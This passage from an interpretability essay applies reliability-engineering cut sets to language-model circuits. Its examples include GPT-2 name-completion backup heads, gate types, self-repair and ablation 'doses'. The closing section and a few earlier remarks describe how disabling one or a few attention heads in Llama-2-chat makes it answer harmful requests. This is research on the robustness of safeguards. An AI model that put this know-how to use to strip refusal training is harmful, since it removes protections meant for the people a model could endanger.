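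### Testing every subset of a short list

A researcher with a short list H of suspected components may want to know whether the behaviour persists no matter which k or fewer of them are removed. Adolfi and colleagues call this problem circuit robustness. It is coNP-complete in general, but the computation time grows exponentially only with the length of the list, so checking a short list is practical even when the rest of the network is large.

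A list of 20 components has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets. At ten tests per second, testing them all takes about 29 hours, while a list of 30 would take more than three years. If at most three components are removed at a time, a list of 20 has only 1,350 groups to test. Yavuz's list of 12 neurons and He and colleagues' list of 14 heads were short enough to test every subset.

The behaviour is monotone on the list if removing a component never brings it back. A complete set of results is enough to check this without running the model again. For longer lists, a researcher can remove the components one at a time in many random orders and check whether the behaviour ever returns. Estimates of Shapley values already involve such runs. A single return disproves monotonicity, but finding none in a sample doesn't prove it.

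This strategy can miss a small cut set if the researcher leaves one of its components off the list. A list based on single ablations is especially likely to leave out backup components.

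## Name completion in GPT-2 small: backup heads and OR gates

The best-known backup components in a language model are attention heads in GPT-2 small. Researchers found them in 2022 while studying how the model finishes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name the prompt doesn't repeat. Researchers have studied this task many times since, so the evidence on how redundancy affects the model's cut sets is unusually detailed.

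### How the model picks the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together these heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. The main groups are:

- **Duplicate token heads**, which detect that "John" has appeared before. Induction heads and previous token heads do the same by another route.
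- **S-inhibition heads** (S for subject), which carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer later heads away from "John".
- **Name mover heads**, which copy the remaining name to the output.
- **Negative name mover heads**, which push against the name they attend to.

A language model gives each possible next token a score called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averages 3.56 in the intact model, which gives the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time. They used mean ablation, replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps the information about grammar.

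They found the name movers by path patching, which replaces one head's output with its value on a different sentence and passes the change along chosen connections only, while all other heads keep their normal outputs. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head) pushed the model's output strongly towards the right name, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushed it away.

### Removing the name movers

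Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching on the ablated model, other heads had taken over the name movers' role. They selected eight of these heads and called them backup name movers.

Only four of the eight backup heads behave much like name movers. Two copy both names about equally, and the other two mostly attend to the repeated name. Some of the recovery came from the negative name movers, which opposed the right answer less than before. One of them, head 10.7, even began to support it.

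Gong and colleagues measured one backup, head 10.6, before and after ablating the name movers. In the intact model, it already attends to the right name but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. After the ablation it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen head's contribution stays near zero. Wang and colleagues guessed that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses this circuit to test one explanation of why heads respond to an ablation elsewhere.

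The three name movers are therefore not a cut set, although they contribute more to the right answer than any other heads. Ablating them to stop the model from saying "Mary" would have almost no effect.

### A weak point further upstream

Wang and colleagues also removed groups of heads from the circuit in isolation, with everything outside the 26 heads already ablated. (The score for the whole circuit is 2.62 here, although their main result implies 3.10.)

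| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| Three name movers | 2.11 |
| Three name movers and six backups | 0.81 |
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| Two negative name movers | 4.07 |

Removing the four S-inhibition heads does more damage than removing nine heads that copy names, probably because name movers and backups both rely on the S-inhibition heads for information about which name not to copy. Similarly, the reactor's two pumps could replace each other but shared a power supply.

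He and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads carry the answer. Swapping in activations from a second prompt at three of these four heads was enough to make the model's answer follow that prompt at a threshold of 0.9. No single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466, so no set of fewer than three heads reaches the threshold.

The size of the cut set depends on the threshold. If only one S-inhibition head is left, the circuit scores between 0.43 and 1.01, depending on which head it is. At a threshold of 0.3, removing three of the four heads never ends the behaviour. At 0.5, removing three is enough if head 7.3 is the one left.

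The circuit isn't monotone either. Removing 9.9 and 10.0 lowers the score to 1.91, but removing 9.6 as well raises it to 2.11. With a threshold of 2, the first two heads would be a cut set but all three would not. That increase is small and may be noise, but removing the negative name movers raises the score far more.

Other models may not have the same weak point. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studies this task in six models by removing small groups of directions at two positions, the repeated name and the end of the prompt. In five of the models, removing either group alone left a score between 0.72 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing both lowered it to 0.55 or less, so the two groups together act as a cut set. In GPT-2 small, removing the group at the repeated name alone was enough. In some of the other models, removing more directions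 at a single position was also enough.

### Testing a circuit for missing and unnecessary heads

The 26-head circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference. A circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, comes closer to the full model. Faithfulness alone therefore can't show that backups are missing, so Wang and colleagues added two criteria.

The first, completeness, requires that removing any set of the circuit's heads have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. If the model has two separate routes to an answer and the circuit contains only one, the circuit fails this test, because removing that route disables the circuit but not the model.

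There are 67 million possible sets of the 26 heads, so Wang and colleagues tested only random sets, whole groups of heads, and sets found by greedy search. The circuit appeared complete on the random sets and whole groups. On the sets found by greedy search, however, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09, nearly the model's full score. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head. The 26 heads therefore don't fully account for how the model behaves when damaged.

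The second criterion, minimality, requires every head to matter after some set of other heads is removed. A backup head passes because it matters once the name movers are gone. A minimal path set, by contrast, excludes any head that could be removed from it without losing the behaviour. For a monotone yes-or-no behaviour, Wang and colleagues' criterion means that every head belongs to at least one minimal cut set of the circuit.

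Niels and Iván, participants in a research training programme in winter 2023–24, show that a circuit can pass this test and still contain useless parts. In their example, one component performs the task alone, and the other two are useless because they cancel each other out, like the paired nodes in the XOR network.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A search that removes one part at a time can easily overlook backups. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain when this happens and propose a remedy in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Their components are edges, the connections that carry one part's output to another. They sort these into three kinds of gate, including an ADDER gate, in which every input contributes its own amount.

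They built a toy transformer with two attention heads feeding each kind of gate. It gives these outputs:

| Gate | Both inputs present | One present | Neither present |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

One way to test an input is to start from a normal run and corrupt that input, replacing its value with the one from an altered prompt (or, in the toy model, with zero). This measures the change from the first column to the second. Corrupting either input of the AND gate drops its output from 1 to 0, so the test finds both inputs. It finds neither input of the OR gate, because the uncorrupted input keeps the output at 1.

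The alternative test starts from a fully corrupted run and restores one input, which measures the change from the third column to the second. In this test, the OR gate's output rises from 0 to 1 and the AND gate's stays at 0. Both corrupting and restoring detect the inputs of an ADDER gate. In the earlier toy example's terms, corrupting measures Birnbaum importance at q = 0 and restoring measures it at q = 1.

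Most methods for finding circuits only corrupt edges. When a greedy search does this to an OR gate, it discards the first input it tries, because the output doesn't change, and keeps the second, which has become essential. Which input it keeps depends on the order of the search. Methods that use gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all other edges in place miss both inputs.

Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the results. Edges found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches should return about the same number of edges, because otherwise some ADDER edges are found by only one search and get the wrong label.

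A test of the labels in GPT-2 small removed one or two edges leading into the same component. For AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one edge did little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

The gates also fit Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit. OR gates almost always combine heads from the same group, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates combine heads from different groups. The three name movers feed an ADDER gate at the output, and ADDER gates contribute more to the output than AND or OR gates do.

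### Does combining the searches help?

Chen and colleagues tested the combined search in GPT-2 small with three circuit-finding methods: one greedy, one gradient-based, and one that learns which edges to keep. The tasks were name completion, choosing a plausible end year for a war, and making a pronoun agree with its subject. They compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 edges.

They judged a circuit's completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model. Removing circuits found by the combined search did noticeably more damage than removing circuits found by corruption alone. The gap was widest for the gradient-based method, which finds no OR edges when it uses corruption alone.

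The combined search also gave more consistent results. For each setting, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair differed. For name-completion circuits of 5,000 edges, the combined search reduced the average difference by 127 edges with the greedy method, 14.5 with the gradient-based method and 510 with the learned method. Chen and colleagues report only these reductions, so it's unclear how much variation remained.

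The combined circuits were about as faithful as those found by corrupting alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes an advantage hard to demonstrate. But for someone trying to end a behaviour, the damage done by removing a circuit is a more relevant measure than faithfulness.

The method can also miss inputs when one gate feeds another. In the fish doorbell, the public and the operator feed an OR gate, whose output feeds an AND gate along with the electricity. Corrupting only the public's input changes nothing because the operator is still there. Restoring only that input in a fully corrupted system also changes nothing, because there is no electricity. Testing inputs one at a time therefore misses both the public and the operator, whether the test corrupts or restores them. Chen and colleagues' analysis avoids this case by assuming that each gate feeds the output directly.

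### The same result in terms of cut sets

From these gates, Chen and colleagues derive two rules:

- The smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates and one input of each OR gate.
- The smallest set whose removal does the most damage contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates and one input of each AND gate.

They don't use the terms, but the first set looks like a minimal path set and the second like a minimal cut set. Their restoring search fits this reading, because it restores as many edges as it can while keeping the output the same as in the fully corrupted run. The edges that must stay corrupted are enough on their own to disable the task, so for a monotone behaviour they form a minimal cut set.

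The reading is exact for a single AND or OR gate, but not always for stacked gates. In the doorbell example, the second rule would select both inputs of the OR gate and one input of the AND gate, even though {E} alone is a cut set.

ADDER gates raise a different problem, because the two rules then refer to different thresholds. Suppose a model's score is

(A₁ AND A₂) + (A₃ OR A₄),

where each bracket is worth 1. Keeping the full score of 2 requires A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. Reducing the score to 0 requires removing A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. But if the behaviour counts as lost as soon as the score falls below 2, the minimal cut sets are {A₁}, {A₂} and {A₃, A₄}.

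### When many small contributions add up

Suppose ten heads each add 1 to a score, and the behaviour needs a score of at least 6. Removing any four heads leaves a score of 6, so the behaviour survives, but removing a fifth ends it. Each of the 252 possible groups of five heads is therefore a minimal cut set.

Reliability engineers call this a k-out-of-n system, because it works as long as at least k of its n components do. The number and size of its minimal cut sets depend on the threshold:

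| Heads needed, out of ten | Size of each minimal cut set | Number of minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 120 |
| 6 | 5 | 252 |
| 3 | 8 | 45 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |

The first row is an AND gate and the last is an OR gate.

When the behaviour needs any six of the ten heads, a greedy search will correctly report five heads whose removal ends it. A search that tries the heads in a different order may report a different five, which is also correct, so neither group is the only location of the behaviour. Two randomly chosen groups of five share only 2.5 heads on average. Ablating any one of the ten heads alone would show no effect.

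The behaviour is easier to locate when heads contribute unequally. Suppose one head adds 3, seven others add 1 each, and the behaviour still needs 6. There are then 21 minimal cut sets made up of the large head and two small ones, and another 21 made up of five small heads. All the smallest cut sets contain the large head, so it is a meaningful part of the location even though the small heads are interchangeable.

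### Overdetermination and preemption

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies to neural networks two categories that philosophers use for causes that can replace each other. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, so Billy's has no effect, although it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption.

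Preemption should be easier to investigate, because researchers can remove the known components and look for new ones, as Wang and colleagues did. With overdetermination, they may have no starting point. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where separate contributions usually add up. Chen and colleagues' OR gates might be examples in a small model, but their tests don't distinguish overdetermination from preemption.

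In a case of preemption, simple ablation misses the first cause if the backup compensates fully, because removing the first cause then changes nothing. Mueller is therefore wrong about such cases when he writes that simple ablation would reveal the first cause and miss only the backup. Wang and colleagues could see the name movers' contribution because path patching held all the other heads at their normal outputs, so the backups couldn't respond.

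Cut sets don't distinguish the two cases either, because we have to stop both throws to save the bottle, whether or not the rocks would arrive together.

### From cut sets to actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of actual causality can distinguish them. It defines which events count as causes of an outcome that has already happened. Caltais and colleagues worked out what three versions of this definition imply for fault trees.

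If only the members of one minimal cut set fail, each is an actual cause of the system's failure under all three versions. If more components fail, the causes under the two older versions are all the members of every minimal cut set that has failed completely. Under the newest version, the causes are the smallest sets of failed components whose repair would have prevented the system's failure. Suppose the electricity (E), the public (P) and the operator (O) all fail. Each is a cause under the older versions, but under the newest there are two joint causes, {E, P} and {E, O}, because repairing either pair would have let the lock open.

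We can also ask which components caused a behaviour that is present. In a monotone AND/OR system with every component present, the causes under the newest definition are exactly the minimal cut sets, because these are the minimal sets whose removal would have ended the behaviour. This follows from a theorem by Caltais and colleagues if we replace failed components with present ones, though they don't apply it to language models.

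It doesn't cover preemption, because ordinary fault trees can't represent one component switching off another. The newest definition itself does cover it, by letting us hold other events fixed as they actually happened. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw alone is the cause. Path patching does much the same when it holds the backup heads at their normal outputs. It therefore helps explain why the model said "Mary", but is a poor way to find out what to remove to stop the model from saying it.

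### Different circuits for the same task

Recent work suggests that interchangeable components are common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five open models in the Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". On each model, they ran a greedy search three times for each of five conditions, which differed in how common the words in the sequences were.

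The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either circuit. For repeated runs with equally common words, the average overlap was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Yet the circuits did the same job. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. In a separate test on small transformers trained to follow two different rules, the same methods did detect the difference between the mechanisms.

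Removing a circuit's edges left accuracy at 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the other six. Each circuit is therefore a cut set as well as an approximate path set, but it has hundreds or thousands of edges, so it is probably far from minimal. If the task is monotone, this also means no working circuit lies entirely outside the one removed.

The edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of the circuits' accuracy alone. Adding the edges found in just one condition raised accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on that one, while adding the same number of random edges helped very little. This looks like threshold behaviour, in which the task needs a shared core and enough edges from a larger pool of interchangeable ones.

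Some tasks may have circuits with no edges in common, and a cut set would then have to include edges from each circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that such circuits exist under certain assumptions. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that standard methods average their scores over all prompts and return one circuit, without testing whether the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts.

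Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs. Researchers could likewise repeat a search for cut sets, changing the order each time. A head that appears in nearly every small cut set is hard to replace, like the large head in the example above. If the sets have little in common, the behaviour probably depends on many interchangeable parts or on several separate weak points.

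## True-or-false verdicts in four chat models: components that respond to ablation

A fault tree assumes that each part keeps doing the same job when another part fails. If one of the reactor's pumps stops, for example, the other still delivers its usual flow. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small violate this assumption because they do more when the name movers are ablated.

Cut sets are still meaningful when components respond to ablation, because the behaviour test runs on the whole ablated model and its result includes whatever the remaining components do. But we can't predict which groups would end the behaviour if ablated by measuring each component in the intact model, unless we also know how the components respond to one another.

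### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the rest of the model respond.

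For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues had expected it to be at least as large, since ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When one attention layer was ablated, a later one could contribute more, which they called the Hydra effect. Some late MLP layers, which normally push the top answer down, also pushed less. For the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, so Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout causes backups can't be right in general.

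McGrath and colleagues also describe two toy systems in which ablating a component x leaves the output unchanged. In one, a later component always cancels x, so x has no net effect. In the other, a later component supplies the missing value when x is ablated. In cut-set terms, x is irrelevant in the first system and one input of an OR gate in the second.

### Self-repair after the loss of one head

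Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head at a time in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using up to a million tokens of general text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, and this compensation is called self-repair.

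Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda identified two mechanisms:

- **Rescaling.** Before the final output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies everything that is left. This made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.
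- **Weaker suppression.** Some neurons in the last MLP layer push against the token that the head promotes, and they push less when the head is gone. A few neurons do much of this, but not the same few on every prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

Rescaling is a by-product of the architecture and involves no backup component. Rushing and Nanda also suggest that each layer may correct errors that remain in the answer built up in the stream, so that a later head does any work an earlier one leaves undone. As evidence, they found heads that contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But heads that do basic jobs, such as induction heads, didn't seem to have replacements. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

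### One or two neurons behind a verdict

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Areeb Ahmad, Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu argue that there is one mechanism after all. They asked the chat versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether individual statements were true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ in one detail, as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" do. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. The score is the verdict margin, which is the average logit of the tokens for the right answer minus the average for the wrong one.

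In each model, a core of neurons supports the right verdict on both true and false statements. The core is one neuron in Llama, out of more than 450,000, and two in each of the other models. To measure its importance, Ahmad and colleagues replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other statement in the pair. The margin fell by 52.7% in Llama, 53.9% in Gemma, 54.9% in Qwen and 56.6% in Mistral.

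These neurons are clearly important, but they are not a cut set under this test, because the average verdict was still correct in all four models. The percentages also overstate the effect of removal, because the swap makes the core signal the wrong answer, which goes further than silencing it. If the margin falls in proportion to the change in the core, silencing it would reduce the margin by only about a quarter.

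### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues place all such replacements on one scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on the current statement and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. A replacement value v then has the dose

dose = (v − m) / (a − m).

A dose of +1 is the neuron's normal activation, −1 is the partner's activation, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither answer.

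Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of (0 − 4)/(6 − 4) = −2 on the true statement, beyond a full swap. On the false statement the dose is (0 − 4)/(2 − 4) = +2, twice the normal signal. Zero ablation would therefore push the model towards answering "false" to everything. Tested only on true statements, the neuron might appear to be a cut set, but on false statements ablating it would make the model more confident.

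Mean ablation has a different problem. If the average activation is 4, the dose is 0 for the pair above. But for a pair with activations of 4.6 and 4.4, the dose is (4 − 4.5)/(4.6 − 4.5) = −5 on one statement and +5 on the other. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 with this method. Replacing the activation with one from a randomly chosen statement gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on whether that statement is true or false, so about half of these replacements barely change the signal.

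### Counterweights and relays

They then measured how 81 directions in later parts of the models respond to the core's dose. Most were single MLP neurons. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen them from the weights alone, because their outputs raise or lower words such as "true", "fake" or "wrong". A direction's contribution E is how far the margin falls when its activation is swapped for the one on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose there. A positive E means that the direction supports the right verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, E lies close to a straight line:

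E = own + γ × dose.

The intercept, labelled "own", is what the direction contributes at dose 0, when the core favours neither answer. The slope, γ, is the direction's response to the core. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, and positive for the other 16, called relays, which pass the core's signal on. This ratio may hold only for directions with such a readable vocabulary.

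For one counterweight in Mistral, the fitted line is

E = −0.39 − 0.40 × dose.

In the intact model, the neuron opposes the right verdict by 0.79. This opposition falls to 0.39 at dose 0 and disappears at −1. The measured values were −0.76 in the intact model and +0.04 at −1. The neuron always counteracts the core in proportion to the core's signal, so its opposition weakens with that signal rather than switching on when the core fails. According to Ahmad and colleagues, earlier studies recorded this weakening of a constant opposition as self-repair.

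The same directions respond in the models before chat training. The weights also partly predict how strongly a direction responds. Directions whose input weights align with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This could help a researcher shortlist components to ablate, although the alignment can't be used to tell whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay.

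### How well the line fits

Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to measurements at doses of −1, 0 and +1, then tested it at −½ and +½. The predictions were typically within 9% of the direction's range and explained from 65% (Mistral) to 91% (Llama) of the variance. This is a fairly easy test, since the new doses lie between the old ones. A curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the response bends slightly. The figure of 68 also comes from a test of whether the slope is zero, not whether the response is straight.

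Below −1, the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 directions stay on their lines. Activations in this range are more extreme than the neuron's activations on either statement.

The approach carries over at least partly to name completion in GPT-2 small. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, seven of the ten later-layer heads they tested responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the negative name mover whose contribution Wang and colleagues had seen change sign, was by far the strongest. But the slope for head 10.6 was indistinguishable from zero, although Gong and colleagues had seen its contribution triple after the name movers were removed. The two studies measured contributions differently, and when Ahmad and colleagues used different reference runs, all ten heads responded. Whether a head counts as a backup can therefore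 depend on details of the measurement.

### One mechanism or several

The linear law may be compatible with the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because the law describes averages over hundreds of matched pairs, while the noise appears between single tokens of ordinary text. Some of that noise might come from the ablation, because a randomly chosen replacement gives each token a different dose. Ahmad and colleagues show how widely doses can vary on their own tasks, but they didn't measure doses on ordinary text.

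Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether rescaling could explain their results. For the strongest direction in each of three models, it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, but a swap replaces one signal with another of similar size, so it needn't shrink the residual stream. They accept that rescaling occurs when researchers delete a component, and that their test doesn't cover that case.

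The claim of a single mechanism goes beyond the evidence, which comes from one-word verdicts and one name-completion circuit. A component that doesn't respond to the core in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation would be an exception, and the study doesn't rule one out. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that counterweights might also explain why refusal partly recovers after an ablation, but they haven't tested this.

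### The same neuron can be a cut set or not

In Llama, the combined margin for a pair of statements is 7.8 in the intact model, 3.7 with the core neuron at a dose of −1, and −1.4 with it at −3. If the test is whether the average verdict is right, this neuron is a cut set at −3 but not at −1.

A dose of −3 is hardly a removal, since it adds a strong signal for the wrong answer. But anyone who can edit a model's activations can apply that dose. A developer who checks a safeguard only with zero ablation could miss a single neuron that an attacker can use to disable the safeguard.

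The dose also affects which counterweights belong in a cut set. At dose 0 a direction's contribution is its intercept, and by the fitted values, 33 of the 52 counterweights still oppose the right verdict, including the strongest in each model. Removing one of these along with the core should strengthen the verdict, so it isn't a backup in the cut-set sense. The other 19 support the verdict at dose 0, most of them only slightly.

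At a dose of −1, some components that oppose the right verdict in the intact model start to support it. One is a neuron in Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". After a full swap of the core, it offsets 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. It might then belong in a cut set, although it wouldn't at dose 0.

### Why single effects don't add up

Suppose a core component C adds 6 to a score, and a counterweight K adds 2 minus half of whatever C adds. The behaviour needs a score of at least 1.

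| Components removed | C adds | K adds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| K | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C and K | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing C lowers the score by 3 and removing K raises it by 1, so if the effects were additive, removing both would leave a score of 3. Removing both actually leaves a score of 0, and {C, K} is the only minimal cut set. The two components act as an OR gate, but K works against the behaviour in the intact model, so a ranking based on single ablations would put it at the bottom.

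The real models also show joint effects that differ from the sum. Ahmad and colleagues tracked 12 directions in Gemma that oppose the right verdict. At a dose of −3, changing either core neuron alone made three of the 12 support the verdict, while changing both made ten support it. In Mistral, the joint response at low doses was greater than the sum of the separate responses, but in Gemma the average joint response was smaller than the sum at every dose (0.43 against 0.47 at −1, for example). The paper describes the low-dose joint response as greater than the sum, which is therefore true of Mistral but not of Gemma. Because the two models differ in this way, a researcher can't correct for the interaction with a fixed rule.

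### Parts that share a load or run at several levels

Reliability engineers also deal with parts that respond to failures. When one cable of a bridge snaps, the others carry more weight and become more likely to snap. In a load-sharing model like this, the cut sets can stay the same, but the failures are no longer independent, so multiplying their probabilities underestimates the risk. Attention heads respond to the loss of another component by changing what they contribute, not by becoming more likely to fail, so load-sharing models are only a loose guide.

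Multi-state models are a closer match because they allow a part to run at several levels. For example, a pump might deliver 0%, 50% or 100% of the flow a plant needs. With two such pumps, the plant fails if one delivers 50% and the other nothing, and raising either pump by one level restores it. Engineers list such borderline combinations of levels instead of minimal cut sets. A researcher could do the same for a language model by listing components with their doses.

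However, these models usually assume that raising a part's level never harms the system, and a counterweight violates that assumption. Extra levels also make the search longer. With two replacement values for each head, testing the 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small would take 41,184 tests.

### A standard replacement value

One way to avoid this is to agree on a single replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a constant chosen for each component and task. They search for the value that keeps the model's predictions, on average, as close as possible to the original ones.

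They argue that an ablation can do harm in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. For example, a swapped activation can make the model treat the prompt as a different one. Zero, mean and randomly drawn replacements all delete the same information, since none depends on the current prompt. If one does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing.

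No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less damage than the optimal constant, because a random replacement is a mixture of fixed values, and its average damage can't be lower than that of the best value in the mixture.

Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on name completion. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as random replacement, so most of the damage measured with the older methods came from spoofing.

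If replacing a group of components with the best possible constants still causes average damage above the threshold for a cut set, the group is also a cut set under zero, mean and random replacement. The reverse isn't true, so some cut sets found with zero ablation may not count as cut sets under optimal ablation. This guarantee holds only for tests of average damage, and a group chosen because replacing it damages predictions in general may not be the one whose replacement ends a particular behaviour. Optimal ablation also doesn't make the test monotone, because a component left in place can still do more harm than a constant would.

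The main obstacle to using optimal ablation is the compute it requires. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so a researcher has to optimise them again for every group. Li and Janson consider this intractable for searches that test one candidate after another, and instead use methods that learn the circuit and the constants together. A search for cut sets could use mean ablation to find candidates and optimal ablation only to check the few that remain.

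The check matters most for claims that a behaviour depends on the information in certain components. A developer who only wants to switch the behaviour off can test just the value that works best. But a developer protecting a safeguard has to consider every value an attacker might choose, and optimal ablation would overstate the safeguard's robustness because it looks for the least harmful value.

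## Refusal of harmful requests: a safeguard that may rest on few heads

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with crime or violence. A small cut set would let anyone with a model's weights switch off this safeguard, so researchers have tried to measure how many components refusal depends on, and then to increase that number.

### One head in Llama-2

In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024), Zhou, Yu and colleagues disabled single attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 1,024 of them. Disabling one head raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7b, a chat model built on the same base model, the share rose from 27% to 55%.

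They scored each head by how much disabling it changed the model's prediction of what to write next. Refusals tend to start alike, so a large change suggested that the model was moving away from refusing. They scored the heads separately for each request, so the 64% is the share of requests the model answered after losing whichever head scored highest for that request, rather than the result of disabling one particular head for every request.

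A second version of the score picks one head for a whole set of requests. When that head was disabled, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 63 percentage points on one test set and 58 on another. If refusal counts as lost once the model answers more than half of the requests, this head is a cut set of size one on both test sets. At a threshold of 90%, neither this head nor any of the larger groups that Zhou and colleagues built by greedy search is a cut set. The best of these groups had three heads and added 72 points. A group of five added only 66, and Zhou and colleagues found that removing too many heads made the model write nonsense, which they counted as harmless.

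The result also depends on how a head is disabled. The method behind these figures disrupted what the head attends to but left its output in place. When Zhou and colleagues instead shrank heads' outputs almost to zero, the groups chosen for a whole test set added at most 3 points, though groups chosen separately for each request added as many as 45. The two methods also selected mostly different heads. So the single point of failure exists for one way of disabling a head, but nobody has shown that it exists for ordinary zero ablation.

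Two features of the test make the figures less certain. The test counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list, which included "I cannot" but also "However". Some harmful answers may therefore have been counted as refusals, and some harmless rambling as harmful. The model also ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that developers usually add. Such instructions, together with a few examples, made two base models with no safety training refuse nearly all harmful requests, so a deployed model might still refuse without the head.

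Zhou and colleagues also replaced all the chat model's attention weights with those of its base model, and the resulting model refused almost as reliably as before. Safety training therefore probably didn't create the important heads. It seems to have changed other parts of the model so that they use information the heads already carried.

### Removing one, two and three heads

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found a much more gradual loss in the same model. They used prompts that already weaken refusal, zeroed the outputs of up to three "safety heads", and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

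| Test set | Intact | One safety head removed | Two removed | Three removed | Three random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 20.8 | 27.1 | 34.0 | 15.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 26 | 28 | 33 | 38 | 25 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58 | 66 | 71 | 75 | 58 |

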